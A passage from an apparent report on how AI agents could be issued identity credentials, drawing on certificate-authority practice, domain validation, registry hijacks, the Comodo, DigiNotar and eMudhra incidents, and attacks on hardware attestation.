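Customers could switch certificate authorities because a website's name does not come from the authority. The owner of shop.example can get a certificate for the same name from another authority, and visitors will not notice. Agent credentials should work the same way, with each agent named under its operator's own domain so that the operator can change issuers and keep the name. If the issuer instead assigns the agent a number, as a passport office does, the operator loses that number and any reputation attached to it when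 the issuer closes.

### Why agents have no equivalent

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls Let's Encrypt the closest model for the widely trusted issuer that agents lack. The Gradient Institute argues that no single party has the standing or funding to create such an issuer. It suggests that a standards body might do so with government money, but says none has taken on the job. In 2024, Chan and colleagues proposed a similar service for people who run their own agents. It would work with popular agent software, so that users could request an ID and attach it automatically. Let's Encrypt stopped issuing client certificates in May 2026.

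Money may be the easier part of the problem. Let's Encrypt could automate its work because domain names already existed, each had only one holder at a time, and each cost a little to register. Agents have no equivalent of domain names. If a free service gave a credential to any agent that asked, one person could collect thousands and use them to post fake reviews or escape a bad reputation. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million registered agents, but security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind them.

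One possible control the Gradient Institute lists is to allow each person only one root credential, from which all their agents' credentials descend. But it warns that checks to enforce this limit usually rely on government documents, phone numbers or payment cards and are not easy to scale. An issuer that did this would have to verify each person's identity, as a bank does, rather than just control of a domain, as Let's Encrypt does.

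Operators that already have a domain can identify their agents without a new certificate authority. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) points out that a service can put each of its agents under a separate subdomain with its own certificate, which Let's Encrypt has made cheap or free. This works when others connect to the agent. When the agent is the caller, its operator can publish the agent's public key on the operator's website and have the agent sign its requests, as in a proposed standard called Web Bot Auth. The service receiving a request then fetches the key over an ordinary secure connection and checks the signature.

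*InterSAGE* (2026) correctly objects that a web certificate ties a key only to a domain, while trust in an agent depends on the combination of developer, code and operator. But one issuer doesn't have to establish all of that. The domain gives the airline a stable name for the operator, and other parties can add signed facts about that name. People who run agents at home without a domain still need an issuer.

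### Identifiers without an issuer

Hardman advocates the Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI), which establishes identity without an issuer. The person or organisation that controls an identifier generates a key pair and computes the identifier from a record containing the public key. Anyone who has the record can repeat the calculation to check that the identifier and public key belong together. A break-in like the one at DigiNotar could not give an attacker control of such an identifier, because no authority assigned it.

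Keys need replacing, so each identifier has a log of key changes. The first entry contains the current public key and a hash of the next one, whose private half stays offline. To change keys, the owner adds an entry with the next public key and a hash of the one after it. Others check that the new key matches the earlier hash. A thief who steals the current key can sign false messages until the owner notices, but cannot replace the key and lock the owner out.

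The controller also chooses several servers, called witnesses, to store the log and sign receipts for new entries. Software called a watcher compares the witnesses' copies. If it finds two different entries at the same position, both signed with the controller's key, anyone can verify that something is wrong.

Hardman argues that this suits identity better than certificates do. A company founded in 1975 is still the same company, but its certificates expire and need replacing every 90 days. Renewal shows only that an authority was willing to sign again, since the holder may have kept the same key for years. KERI's log also links old keys to new ones, which certificates do not. Hardman expects KERI users to move to newer cryptography more easily, because a quantum computer could not easily reverse the hash that hides the next key.

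Hardman acknowledges several limits. A dishonest controller can still show different histories to different people, and this is detected only if watchers compare them. Someone who loses both the current and the next key must abandon the identifier. The most rigorous analysis of how witnesses agree is a 2025 master's thesis from ETH Zurich, whose proofs assume an honest controller, reliable communication and a limited number of faulty witnesses. The lasting key history is also more useful to an operator than to an agent instance that runs for only ten minutes.

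A larger objection is that the airline still does not know whom it is dealing with. KERI can show that today's caller controls the same identifier as last month's, but not whether that caller is a travel company or a thief. Anyone with a bad record can also start again with a new identifier, since they are free. In their 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues divide "identity binding" into checking someone's legal identity and then linking it to the agent, and calculations on a public key cannot do the first step.

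Hardman accepts that KERI moves administrative trust to "attributes", meaning facts about the controller such as its legal name, rather than eliminating it. One example Hardman cites is the verifiable Legal Entity Identifier, a digital version of the code that identifies companies in financial markets. It uses KERI for its keys, but the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a non-profit, authorises the organisations that check companies and issue the credentials. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) names GLEIF among the bodies now working on trust for agents.

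The identity framework KYA-OS also combines self-issued identifiers with outside checks. Grace Rachmany, director of the Decentralized Identity Foundation, says centralised identity solutions break down when agents work across organisations. But in early demonstrations of KYA-OS, a merchant could verify who the human buyer was, which required somebody to have checked the buyer's identity first. Vouched, which donated the framework, sells identity verification.

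So KERI still relies on an issuer, but limits the harm the issuer can do. An organisation that GLEIF has authorised can mistakenly attach a company's name to the wrong identifier, but it cannot take control of the right one. A service that has dealt with the company before can notice that the identifier is different.

The checking also does not need a single universal issuer. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* describes a scheme in which a bank or other service registers the user's public key and can then recognise permissions that the user signs for an agent. A bank already knows its customer. For an airline that does not know the user, Chan and colleagues (2025) suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the person's identity and disclose it only when necessary, much as internet providers identify subscribers in criminal investigations.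 They say that it "remains to be seen" how this would work for agents.

### Limiting what an issuer can vouch for

Relying parties can reduce the damage from any bad issuer by accepting its credentials for only a narrow range of subjects. On the web, name constraints do this. If an intermediate certificate permits only names under travel.example, a browser that enforces the constraint will reject any certificate its holder signs for airline.example.

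Few certificate authorities accepted constraints, because browsers enforced them unevenly and accepting them would have meant losing sales. Site owners had little reason to press for constraints either. A bank gains nothing when its own authority accepts one, because the danger comes from all the other authorities that can issue certificates for the bank's domain.

Browser makers imposed limits after some failures. In December 2013 Google discovered that an intermediate under the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI had issued unauthorised certificates for Google's domains. Chrome then accepted ANSSI's certificates only for French top-level domains such as .fr. In 2014, after a similar incident, Chrome restricted India's government authority to a short list of Indian domains. Google had to put these limits in Chrome's code because the standard procedure for checking a certificate chain does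 not require software to enforce constraints written in the root certificate.

Limiting which authorities can vouch for a name also has a drawback, which partly explains why the web never applied such limits to everyone. Cloudflare's customers could leave Let's Encrypt for a day because other authorities could vouch for the same names. If each name had only one permitted authority, a fault at that authority would leave its sites unable to get certificates elsewhere.

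Workload identity avoids much of this conflict. A browser accepts any root for any name, but a service that uses SPIFFE keeps a separate set of root keys for each trust domain. When a caller presents the name spiffe://travel.example/booking, the service checks the credential against only the keys for travel.example, so a key stolen from hotel.example can't be used to forge a credential for this name. The operator of a trust domain issues its own credentials and can replace its root, so it doesn't need a competing authority.

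The service must still get the right keys for travel.example. Business partners can exchange them when they sign a contract. Strangers will probably download them from the operator's website, which brings back the web's weakness. An attacker with a false certificate for that site could substitute other keys. The service would reduce this risk by keeping a copy of keys it saw earlier and treating sudden changes with suspicion.

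Limits on issuers can cover more than names. *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (2026) proposes machine-readable rules on who may register agents in an open network and which kinds of agents each directory may list. A directory allowed to list manufacturing agents would need separate permission to list medical ones. The same approach could limit each outside issuer to what it knows about. An airline could accept credentials from a government only for companies on that government's register, from a payment network only for payments, and from an AI developer only for agents that the developer hosts.

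### Matching issuers to uses

The right combination depends on how much the parties have in common. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes agents under one organisation, agents of several organisations with agreed rules, and open environments where nobody is in charge. Inside one company, a private authority is enough. For work between organisations, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests decentralised identifiers if there is no authority they all trust. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) instead uses two certificates, one from a private authority for the agent's registered identity and one from a public authority for connections between trust domains. The *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* design also federates separate organisations.

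Organizations that have a contract with each other can usually use their existing private certificate authorities, because each knows who the other is. On the open web, the operator should still issue credentials to its own instances, but a third party should vouch for the operator. Not every request needs these credentials. Chan and colleagues recommended in 2024 that services continue to admit AI systems without IDs, perhaps with tighter rate limits, and require IDs only for actions such as large payments.

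| Use | Who issues the agent's credential | Who vouches for the operator | Limit to enforce | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside one company | The company's private authority | Nobody else needs to | Only names in the company's own trust domain | One break-in can affect all its agents |
| Between companies | Each operator's private authority | The contract, or a body the partners have agreed on | Each partner's keys work only for its own names | A partner may be careless with its keys or its agents |
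| Open web, operator with a domain | The operator, using keys published under its domain | A public certificate authority for the domain; a company register, commercial authority or GLEIF-authorised issuer for the legal entity | The operator speaks only for its own agents, and outside issuers only for facts they have checked | A false web certificate could let an attacker substitute keys |
| Open web, agent on a home computer | The user's own software, with a self-issued key | For purchases, a bank or payment network; otherwise an intermediary that reveals the user's identity only in a dispute | The bank or network vouches only for payments | Outside payments, no widely trusted intermediary exists yet |

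## Checking the applicant and the software before issuing

Before issuing a credential for travel.example's booking agent, the issuer has to confirm that the applicant controls the name travel.example. If the credential also describes the agent's software, someone has to confirm that the agent is actually running that software. Certificate authorities have long experience checking who controls a name. Checking the software depends on special features of the server's processor, which researchers defeated several times in 2025 with equipment costing less than 1,000 dollars.

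### How an authority checks a domain

Most authorities now use a challenge, as Google's *HTTPS certificate industry phasing out less secure domain validation methods* explains. For travel.example it would work like this:

1. The applicant asks for a certificate for travel.example and sends the public key that the certificate should contain.
2. The authority replies with a random value that nobody could have guessed.
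3. The applicant puts the value somewhere that only the domain's controller should be able to change. This can be a file on the website or a record in the domain name system (DNS), the directory that computers use to find the server for a name.
4. The authority looks up the value from several places on the internet. It also looks for a record of which authorities may issue certificates for the domain.
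5. If the results agree and the record allows it, the authority signs the certificate.

Cimaszewski, Birge-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically-Secured Domain Validation*, studied 90 days of records from one large certificate authority in 2024, covering more than 400 million domains. Applicants proved control of 68% of the domains through the website and 30.8% through a DNS record. Authorities have also accepted weaker proof, such as a reply to an email, a phone call or a letter. The CA/Browser Forum is phasing out 11 of these older methods by March 2028.

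Anyone who intercepts the authority's lookup during the challenge can supply the expected value, because the authority can't require an encrypted connection to a site that may not have a certificate yet. Attackers have done this remotely. Internet networks announce to each other which addresses they can reach, and a false announcement can divert traffic for long enough to pass the check. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC067v3* (2024) cites attackers who obtained certificates this way and impersonated websites, including in attacks on the cryptocurrency services KLAYswap and Celer Bridge.

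A false routing announcement often misleads only part of the internet, so an authority can catch it by repeating the lookup from another location. *Securing Internet Applications from Routing Attacks* (2020) reports that one extra location raises the chance of catching a localised attack from 61% to 84%. The Forum's 2024 ballot made extra locations compulsory, and no member voted against it.

The minimum number of remote locations has since risen in stages. A rule quoted in Bonjean's *Clarification on multiple RIR requirement for MPIC* (2026) required three from 15 March 2026. The SSL Store's *An Explainer Guide on Multi-Perspective Issuance Corroboration (MPIC)* lists four from June and five from 15 December. Two locations count as distinct only if they are at least 500 km apart, according to a copy of the rules titled *Multi-Perspective Issuance Corroboration*.

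Since March 2026, authorities have also had to check DNSSEC digital signatures, which let them detect forged DNS answers. The rule came after Cimaszewski and colleagues tested six leading authorities and found that DigiCert and GoDaddy were not checking the signatures. It only helps domains that sign their records, and fewer than 6% of domains in the 2024 data did.

### How a domain names its authorities

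The record that the authority looks for in step 4 is called a Certification Authority Authorization (CAA) record. Hallam-Baker, Stradling and Hoffman-Andrews (2019), in *DNS Certification Authority Authorization (CAA) Resource Record*, set out the current standard for these records. The record for travel.example might be:

`CAA 0 issue "letsencrypt.org"`

Every authority except Let's Encrypt must then refuse to issue. If an authority finds no record for the exact name, it checks the name above it, so a record for travel.example also covers booking.travel.example. If it finds none at any level, it may issue the certificate. Only 13.3% of the domains in the 2024 data had a CAA record that applied to them.

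With a simple record, an attacker can still apply to the permitted authority and try to pass its challenge. Feisty Duck's *ACME CAA Extensions to Become Mandatory* describes two additions that make this harder. One limits requests to a named customer account, and the other limits proof to a particular method. The account has its own private key, so an attacker who diverts the authority's traffic still cannot make a request in the owner's name.

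These additions are easy to misuse. Cimaszewski and colleagues found that the Tor Project, which makes software for browsing anonymously, had restricted Let's Encrypt to one account but had also listed DigiCert and GlobalSign without restrictions, so an attacker could have applied to either of those. Many authorities also ignore the additions, though they will have to follow them from March 2027, according to the forum thread *ACME CAA Extensions to Become Mandatory*.

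### The 2026 registry hijacks

All these checks assume that the domain's owner controls its DNS records. Each top-level domain, such as .com or .gh, has a registry that keeps the master list of the names under it and the servers that answer for each name. Whoever controls the registry can point any of those names at different servers.

In September 2026, attackers took control of the registries for .gh (Ghana), .sl (Sierra Leone) and .as (American Samoa). Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) reports that the attackers changed DNS records and obtained certificates for several Google domains and for other organisations. When a certificate authority asked for a random value in the DNS records for google.com.gh, the attackers could put it there. Checking from more locations would not have helped, because every location would have received the same false records.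 Google said it had no reason to believe that the certificate authorities had done anything wrong.

The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack .gh, .sl, and .as Registries to Obtain Certificates* (2026) searched the public certificate logs for a small set of Google and YouTube names and found 12 certificates covering seven domains. Let's Encrypt issued 11 and ZeroSSL issued one.

| Registry | First certificate logged | Certificates for Google and YouTube names | Date of revocation |
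|---|---|---|---|
| .gh | 22 September, 11:03 | 2 | 26 September |
| .sl | 25 September, 04:36 | 6 | 26 September for one, 1 October for five |
| .as | 27 September, 03:33 | 4 | 1 October |

CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* reports that the Australian news site iTnews compared the logs with Chrome's list of blocked certificates and counted 32 across all the victims. Most of the certificates from each hijack appeared within about 90 minutes. The authorities took between a day and a half and nearly a week to revoke the ones that The Hacker News found. The attackers obtained their first .as certificate about a day after the authorities had revoked both .gh certificates.

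Google says it learned of the hijacks in the week before its announcement on 6 October. It blocked the certificates for its own domains in Chrome through an emergency list and worked with the authorities to have them revoked. It then used the public logs to find other victims, including well-known global brands, and blocked their certificates too. But it warned that it might have missed some domains and that its blocks do not reliably protect people who use other browsers. In the announcement, Google did not name the attackers, explain how they got into the registries, or say whether they had used the certificates to read anyone's data.

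Google advised domain owners to watch the logs for all their domains, even unused ones, and to publish strict CAA records tied to an account. *Attackers Hijack Three ccTLDs to Obtain Google Certificates* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that such a record can't stop a certificate from being issued during a hijack, because the attacker controls the DNS and can remove the record. Authorities may reuse a successful domain check, so an attacker who passed one during the hijack could get more certificates even after the owner recovers the domain, unless the owner restores the CAA record.

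Certificate authorities may reuse a check for up to 200 days. This limit will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 10 days in March 2029, according to *Hackers hijack .gh registries* (2026), which reprints an article from The Hacker News. Let's Encrypt already limits reuse to 30 days and plans to cut this to seven hours by 2028.

Much the same thing had happened nine years earlier, in autumn 2017, when attackers got into the registry for Togo's .tg through a flaw in its software and obtained certificates for several domains. In the discussion started by Cater (2017), *tg Certificates Issued by Let's Encrypt*, Kathleen Wilson of Mozilla called the incident "a new scenario". Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates for .tg names and resumed two weeks later, after the registry's operator confirmed the break-in.

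Comodo's records from the same period show how little an authority can learn from a successful check. Comodo had been rejecting applications for names under gouv.tg, which belongs to Togo's government, but from 25 October many suddenly passed, and Comodo issued certificates covering about 170 such names. Robin Alden of Comodo said the cause might have been the attack or a burst of activity by the government, and that it was hard to tell which.

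Participants in the 2017 discussion suggested refusing certificates for domains under badly run registries, or using ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, to press those registries to improve. But refusing certificates would also punish honest businesses in the registry's country, and ICANN has little power over country registries. A browser maker cannot remove a registry the way it can remove a certificate authority.

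### What agent names inherit from registries

An operator that names its agents under its domain, or publishes their keys on its website, depends on the registry in the same way. Someone who hijacks the registry can obtain a certificate for travel.example, put different keys on a copy of its website and sign requests as the travel company's agents, even if the company has fully protected its own systems.

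The hijack could be easier to exploit with agents than with websites. An attacker who impersonates a website has to wait for visitors, and each visitor's software must look up the false address. An attacker with a false agent starts the exchange and can choose which airline to contact and when. The airline then fetches the false keys during the hijack. If it stores them for a week, it will keep accepting the false agent for that week, even if the company recovers its domain sooner. Revoking the website's certificate would not remove the stored keys.

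A service could impose a waiting period after a sudden key change. *Securing Internet Applications from Routing Attacks* proposes one for certificate authorities, which would accept a network route to a domain only after it had been in use for a minimum time. This would force an attack to last more than a day. An airline could likewise wait a day before accepting purchases signed with a new key, unless the operator's previous key had signed the new one. If the 2026 hijacks were as short as the bursts of certificates suggest, a one-day delay would have defeated them. An operator that had lost its old key would also have to wait, but the airline could still let the operator's agents search for flights in the meantime.

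DNSSEC offers less protection here, because the registry publishes the fingerprint of each domain's signing key, and an attacker who compromised the registry could replace it. Cimaszewski and colleagues exclude compromised parent domains from the attacks their design is meant to stop. The .gh domain did not use DNSSEC at the end of October 2026, according to CircleID's *DNSSEC in Ghana*.

Checking DNSSEC signatures can sometimes delay an attack, though. In April 2026, an attacker redirected eth.limo, a domain used to reach cryptocurrency-related websites, to different DNS servers. In *Work at the CA/Browser Forum (DNSSEC Ballot SC-085v2) Directly Mitigating an Attack*, Birge-Lee (2026) reports that DNS software that checked signatures had stored the fingerprint of the real key. The attacker did not have that key, so the software returned an error instead of the false address.

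Operators can also reduce the risk by choosing a well-run registry for their agents' names, even if their websites use a national one. An issuer should record which domain check it relied on and when, so that it can later find every credential that depends on a check made during a hijack. Mozilla had to ask certificate authorities to search for .tg certificates in 2017 because the public logs were not yet compulsory.

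### Comodo and outsourced checks

Comodo sold certificates partly through resellers and relied on some of them to act as registration authorities, which check applicants on behalf of the certificate authority. An attacker obtained the username and password of one such reseller in southern Europe and used the account to order nine certificates on the evening of 15 March 2011.

Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011) lists the names on the nine certificates. Three were for login.yahoo.com, and one each was for www.google.com, mail.google.com, login.live.com, login.skype.com and addons.mozilla.org, the site where Firefox users get browser extensions. The ninth was for "global trustee", which is not a domain name, so no genuine domain check could have approved it.

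At the time, 9% of Comodo's partners, including the compromised one, could order certificates using their own domain checks instead of Comodo's, according to Silicon UK. Comodo's own check was to email an address at the domain, or the address in the domain's public registration record, and wait for confirmation. This check was fairly weak, but it would probably have stopped the attacker, because there is no sign that someone with a reseller's password could also read email sent to Google or Yahoo.

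An internal check at Comodo caught the fraud almost immediately, while the attacker was still using the account. eWEEK's *Comodo's SSL Certification Attack Only One Step in a Larger Attack* reports that the attacker is known to have received only one of the nine certificates before Comodo suspended the account, and that Comodo revoked all nine. Someone broke into another reseller's account on 26 March but failed to get a certificate. Comodo's *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011) attributes the failure to controls added after the first attack.

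Comodo had signed the certificates directly with a root. If the partner had done more damage, browser makers could have cut it off only by distrusting that root and every other site that relied on it. If each partner had had its own intermediate certificate, browser makers could have distrusted just that partner's intermediate.

The Baseline Requirements now let certificate authorities delegate much of their work, but the authorities must check for themselves that an applicant controls the domain. Agent issuers will also be tempted to outsource. A payment network might let thousands of banks approve agents, and an issuer that needs to know an operator's legal identity will probably hire a company that specialises in checking documents. The issuer can't easily repeat a document check, but it should itself run any check that a program can do, such as asking the applicant to sign a random value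 or looking up the domain, even if a partner has already done so.

The issuer can limit what someone can do with a stolen partner account by giving each partner an intermediate certificate that works only for the operators that partner has enrolled, and by setting a daily limit on new credentials. A reseller that normally serves small businesses in one country should not be able to get a credential for Google's agents unless someone at the issuer reviews the request.

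### Checking the software with attestation

A domain check doesn't verify anything about the program that will use the credential. In many workload identity systems, the issuer trusts the host machine to report which program is asking. This is reasonable within a company that controls its own machines. An airline has less reason to trust a report from a stranger's computer, since the stranger can make the computer report anything.

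Hardware attestation tries to solve this by having the processor vouch for the software. Intel and AMD sell server processors that can run a program in a protected area, encrypting its memory so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter it. An issuer can use this as follows:

1. The processor loads the agent's software into the protected area and computes a hash of it, called the measurement.
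2. The software generates a key pair and keeps the private key inside the protected area.
3. The processor produces a report containing the measurement, a fingerprint of the new public key and a random value from the issuer, which shows that the report is fresh. An attestation key that belongs to that particular machine signs the report.
4. The issuer checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates up to the chip maker's root. It also checks that the chip maker still considers the processor and its firmware secure.
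5. The issuer compares the measurement with a list of software it has approved. If it finds a match, it signs a short-lived credential for the new public key.

This resembles the way a browser checks a website, with a measurement in place of a domain name.

### What attestation can show about an agent

For the booking agent, the measurement can cover the program's code and any instructions built into it. If the operator runs the language model in the same protected area, the measurement can also cover the model file. Attestation could then reveal that an operator had substituted a cheaper model for the approved one it claimed to use.

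The issuer needs to know what software the approved measurement identifies. Someone must have inspected the source code and confirmed that building it produces software with that hash. The issuer has to repeat this for every update, which could happen several times a week. If the agent sends its requests to a model on another company's servers, the measurement covers only the program, and the company hosting the model would need to provide its own attestation.

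A larger limitation is that the measurement describes the software only when it starts. The traveller's request, the web pages the agent reads and its notes from earlier tasks all arrive later. The code of ordinary software fairly narrowly determines what such data can make it do. A language model may treat any of the text as an instruction, so two copies with identical measurements can behave in opposite ways. Nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour from its file either, so even a perfect match doesn't show whether the model will pursue the traveller's goals.

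Attestation is more useful for the ordinary code around the model. Suppose the booking program refuses any payment above the traveller's limit and records every purchase, whatever the model outputs. A reviewer can read and test that code, and the measurement then shows that the reviewed version is running. The airline learns that the model could not get past those limits, but it learns nothing about how the model will behave within them. A designer who wants attestation to provide evidence of safety should therefore put the important limits in this outer program and keep it small enough to review.

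### The 2025 attacks on attestation hardware

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, three attacks on these protections. All three require physical access to the server.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Servers affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About 50 dollars | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | Access to protected memory on Intel, and false attestation on AMD |
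| WireTap | Less than 1,000 dollars | Intel servers with DDR4 memory | Theft of an attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Less than 1,000 dollars | Intel and AMD servers with newer DDR5 memory | Theft of Intel attestation keys and of other keys from protected AMD systems |

TEE.fail, by a team including researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, was probably the most serious because it worked on current, fully updated servers. It affected Intel's SGX and TDX protections and AMD's SEV-SNP. With a stolen Intel key, the researchers could produce attestations for unprotected software, and these attestations met Intel's own standard of trust. They could also undermine the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips, which relies partly on the server's main processor. Someone could then run an AI model unprotected while customers saw evidence that it was protected.

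The chip makers did not dispute that the attacks worked. Intel and AMD replied that these features are not designed to resist physical attacks, and AMD said it did not plan to issue a fix. Intel said fuller memory protection would significantly increase the cost of running servers. Nvidia said physical security at the data centre reduces the risk.

Their position makes sense for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud provider. The bank mainly fears remote intruders, and the provider has guards, cameras and a reputation to protect. The position is much weaker for an airline that wants to know what software an unfamiliar operator is running. The operator may own the server and can open it in private. It also has the most to gain from lying about its software, and 1,000 dollars would not deter a serious fraudster. If an agent runs on a home computer, the person who might cheat also has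 physical access to the machine.

### The chip maker as a certificate authority

In attestation, the chip maker acts as a certificate authority. It holds the root key, certifies the keys of individual machines and decides when to revoke a certificate. The issuer that checks an attestation relies on the chip maker much as a browser relies on the authority that issued a website's certificate.

Just as any certificate authority on the web can vouch for any domain, any genuine Intel server can vouch for any software to an issuer that accepts all such servers. A thief who extracts the attestation key from one second-hand server could use it to vouch for false copies of every approved agent, running anywhere. The chip maker can revoke the key, but only after somebody notices the fraud.

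In some ways the chip maker is harder to replace than a certificate authority. A website can get a certificate for the same name from another authority within minutes, but an Intel processor cannot get an attestation from AMD. If an issuer stopped trusting Intel, it would have to reject honest operators who use its processors until they bought other hardware. Browser makers can threaten to remove a careless authority partly because its customers can go elsewhere, and no body with comparable power supervises the chip makers.

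Issuers can still narrow what they accept. A cloud provider can publish a list of the processors in its own buildings, and an issuer can refuse attestations from any others. Someone who stole a key from a processor elsewhere then couldn't use it to get a credential from that issuer, though the issuer would have to trust the cloud provider as well as the chip maker. The issuer can also limit how many credentials it grants based on attestations from one processor, since attestations that place 50,000 booking agents on a single server are probably false.

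The airline can do without attestation for the flight booking, because the agent's code does not determine who will pay or whom to contact. A hospital that lets an outside agent read patient records has a better reason to ask for attestation, because it wants to be sure that the program does not keep copies. The hospital should accept attestation only from servers in buildings that the agent's operator cannot enter.

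## Protecting issuing keys and preparing for their loss

Checking applicants carefully doesn't protect an issuer if someone else can use its private key. Anyone who can use that key can create a validly signed credential for any name the issuer may vouch for. Certificate authorities reduce this danger by keeping the root's key in a vault and using only the intermediates' keys for daily work. They normally keep both kinds of key in hardware security modules, devices that sign data on request but don't let anyone copy the key.

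DigiNotar had such a module in 2011, and an intruder used it to sign hundreds of false certificates. In 2025 the Indian authority eMudhra generated keys so predictable that anyone could calculate them, and nobody reported the problem for about eighteen months. Even a perfectly guarded key can be lost if someone finds a weakness in its algorithm. That possibility became urgent in December 2026, when Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting one very common type of authority key.

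### The break-in at DigiNotar

DigiNotar sold certificates for websites, legally binding signatures, and Dutch government services. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report by the security company Fox-IT, reconstructed the break-in from about 400 disk images.

| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | The intruder enters DigiNotar's public web servers |
| 1 July | The intruder reaches the part of the network that holds the certificate servers |
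| 10 July | The intruder issues the first rogue certificate, after eight days of attempts |
| 19 July | DigiNotar detects the break-in |
| 28 August | A rogue certificate for google.com appears in public |
| 30 August | DigiNotar asks Fox-IT to investigate |
| 3 September | DigiNotar appoints an operational director who acts for the Dutch state |

DigiNotar kept its certificate servers in a secure room, with no direct connection to the internet. It had divided its network into 24 segments, but the firewall rules between them had many exceptions. The intruder took over the web servers, then some office computers, and relayed a remote desktop connection through them. This let the intruder operate the certificate servers as if sitting in front of them.

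After 19 July, DigiNotar revoked the rogue certificates it knew about and hired a security firm. By the end of the month it believed it had contained the problem, but it had missed a certificate that covered every subdomain of google.com. For weeks, someone used it to intercept traffic meant for Google. False DNS answers probably sent the victims to the attacker's servers. The victims' browsers checked with DigiNotar whether the certificate was still valid, and these checks came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. This is only a rough count of the people affected, because several users can share an address and old browsers such as Internet Explorer 6 did not run the check.

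The intruder left a signature on one of DigiNotar's certificate servers, and investigators had found the same signature after the Comodo attack in March. Comodo had caught the fraud while it was happening and knew which nine certificates to revoke, but DigiNotar never had a complete list of its fraudulent certificates.

### Why nobody could measure the damage

Fox-IT identified 531 rogue certificates but warned that there could be more. The intruder had full administrative rights on all eight certificate servers. Each server stored its own logs, so the intruder could delete or alter any record, and Fox-IT found evidence of both. A lack of suspicious entries therefore did not prove that nothing had happened. Fox-IT also found serial numbers on several servers that did not match DigiNotar's official records and may have belonged to rogue certificates that nobody has seen.

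DigiNotar's software may have been able to produce a certificate that matched a customer's genuine one in everything but the key, including the serial number and dates. Searching the records would not expose such a copy. Because Fox-IT could not rule this out, every certificate from the affected servers was suspect, including those of customers the intruder had not targeted.

The hardware module could have helped DigiNotar narrow down which keys the intruder had misused. The intruder could use a key only while it was active, and staff activated keys by inserting smartcards. Proof that a card had stayed in the vault throughout would have ruled out misuse of the matching keys. DigiNotar reported this for only one card, which belonged to a server for retail payment certificates, and had no records of when staff had used the others. Logs also showed that some servers had been signing lists of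 revoked certificates automatically. Staff had left keys active for this purpose, which meant the intruder could use them too.

An agent issuer will find it harder to keep its signing keys offline than DigiNotar would have. If its credentials last an hour, it has to sign new ones all day, so it can keep its root key offline but not the key that signs credentials. A hardware security module that counts its own signatures would help the issuer detect unrecorded use of that key. If the module has signed 10,000 credentials and the issuer's records list only 9,900, someone has used the key 100 times without recording it.

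The uncertainty extended to the Dutch government because one of the servers with unexplained serial numbers had issued both the government's certificates and those for legally binding signatures. The usual rules required revoking all of DigiNotar's certificates, but Hoogstraaten and colleagues note that the effect of revocation differed between uses and had to be assessed separately for each. At the government's request, Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands by a week so that public bodies could replace their certificates. Dutch users who relied on automatic updates stayed exposed that week so that public services could keep running. A Dutch court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

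### eMudhra's predictable keys

eMudhra's failure needed no intruder. Its eight weak keys used elliptic-curve cryptography, in which everyone starts from the same published point, G, on a particular curve. The private key is a whole number, k. The public key, Q, is the point reached by adding G to itself k times:

Q = kG

A computer can get from k to Q in a few hundred operations, because it can keep doubling instead of adding G one copy at a time. With a random 384-bit k, working backwards from Q would take about 2¹⁹² steps by the best published method, far more than any computer can perform. This protection disappears if k is easy to guess. According to *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* (Greig, 2026), one of eMudhra's private keys was the number four. Anyone could have found it by calculating G, 2G, 3G and 4G and comparing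 each with the public key in the certificate.

Markovic (2026) reports in *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* that an attacker could recover eMudhra's signing keys in under a second. Six of the eight intermediate certificates were for websites and two were for signing software, according to the Indian government advisory described in *CERT-In warns of security risk in eight eMudhra digital certificates* (Kumar, 2026). Certificate authorities create keys like these in a key ceremony, a formal procedure in which staff follow a written script. In a comment quoted in *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident* (Hochstein, 2026), a man who appears to work for eMudhra blamed a flaw in that day's script. eMudhra has hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate.

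A researcher called Wayne reported the problem on Saturday, 17 October 2026, and proved it by signing the message "We have a problem here" with each of the eight keys. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) gives the time of the report as 18:05 UTC. Chrome and Firefox blocked the intermediates that day, Apple on the 19th and Microsoft on the 20th, according to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a website that explains the incident and lets people test their software.

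Chrome blocked the keys themselves, and therefore any certificate that contained them. Removing eMudhra's own root would have left its intermediates with a second route to a trusted root, because another authority, Sectigo, had also signed certificates for them.

eMudhra announced within five days that it would leave the global website certificate business and move its customers to other authorities. Chrome had already removed one of its two roots. The other had no known weak keys beneath it, but the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* explains that eMudhra had not given convincing answers about how it handled its keys. Chrome therefore decided to reject certificates under that root if they first appeared in a public log after 16 November, while continuing to accept older ones. Some customers still had trouble. Mozilla's *eMudhra*,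 the public record of the incident, links to reports that two Indian government websites would not load.

### Software the browsers' blocks did not reach

The weak keys probably never endangered browser users. The public logs contained no certificates from these intermediates, and the main browsers reject certificates that lack proof of logging. Many other programs do not require that proof, and nobody knows whether attackers used the keys against them. Most of those programs also ignore the lists that browsers use to block certificates, so they needed new versions.

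| Software | How the fix arrived | Who had to act |
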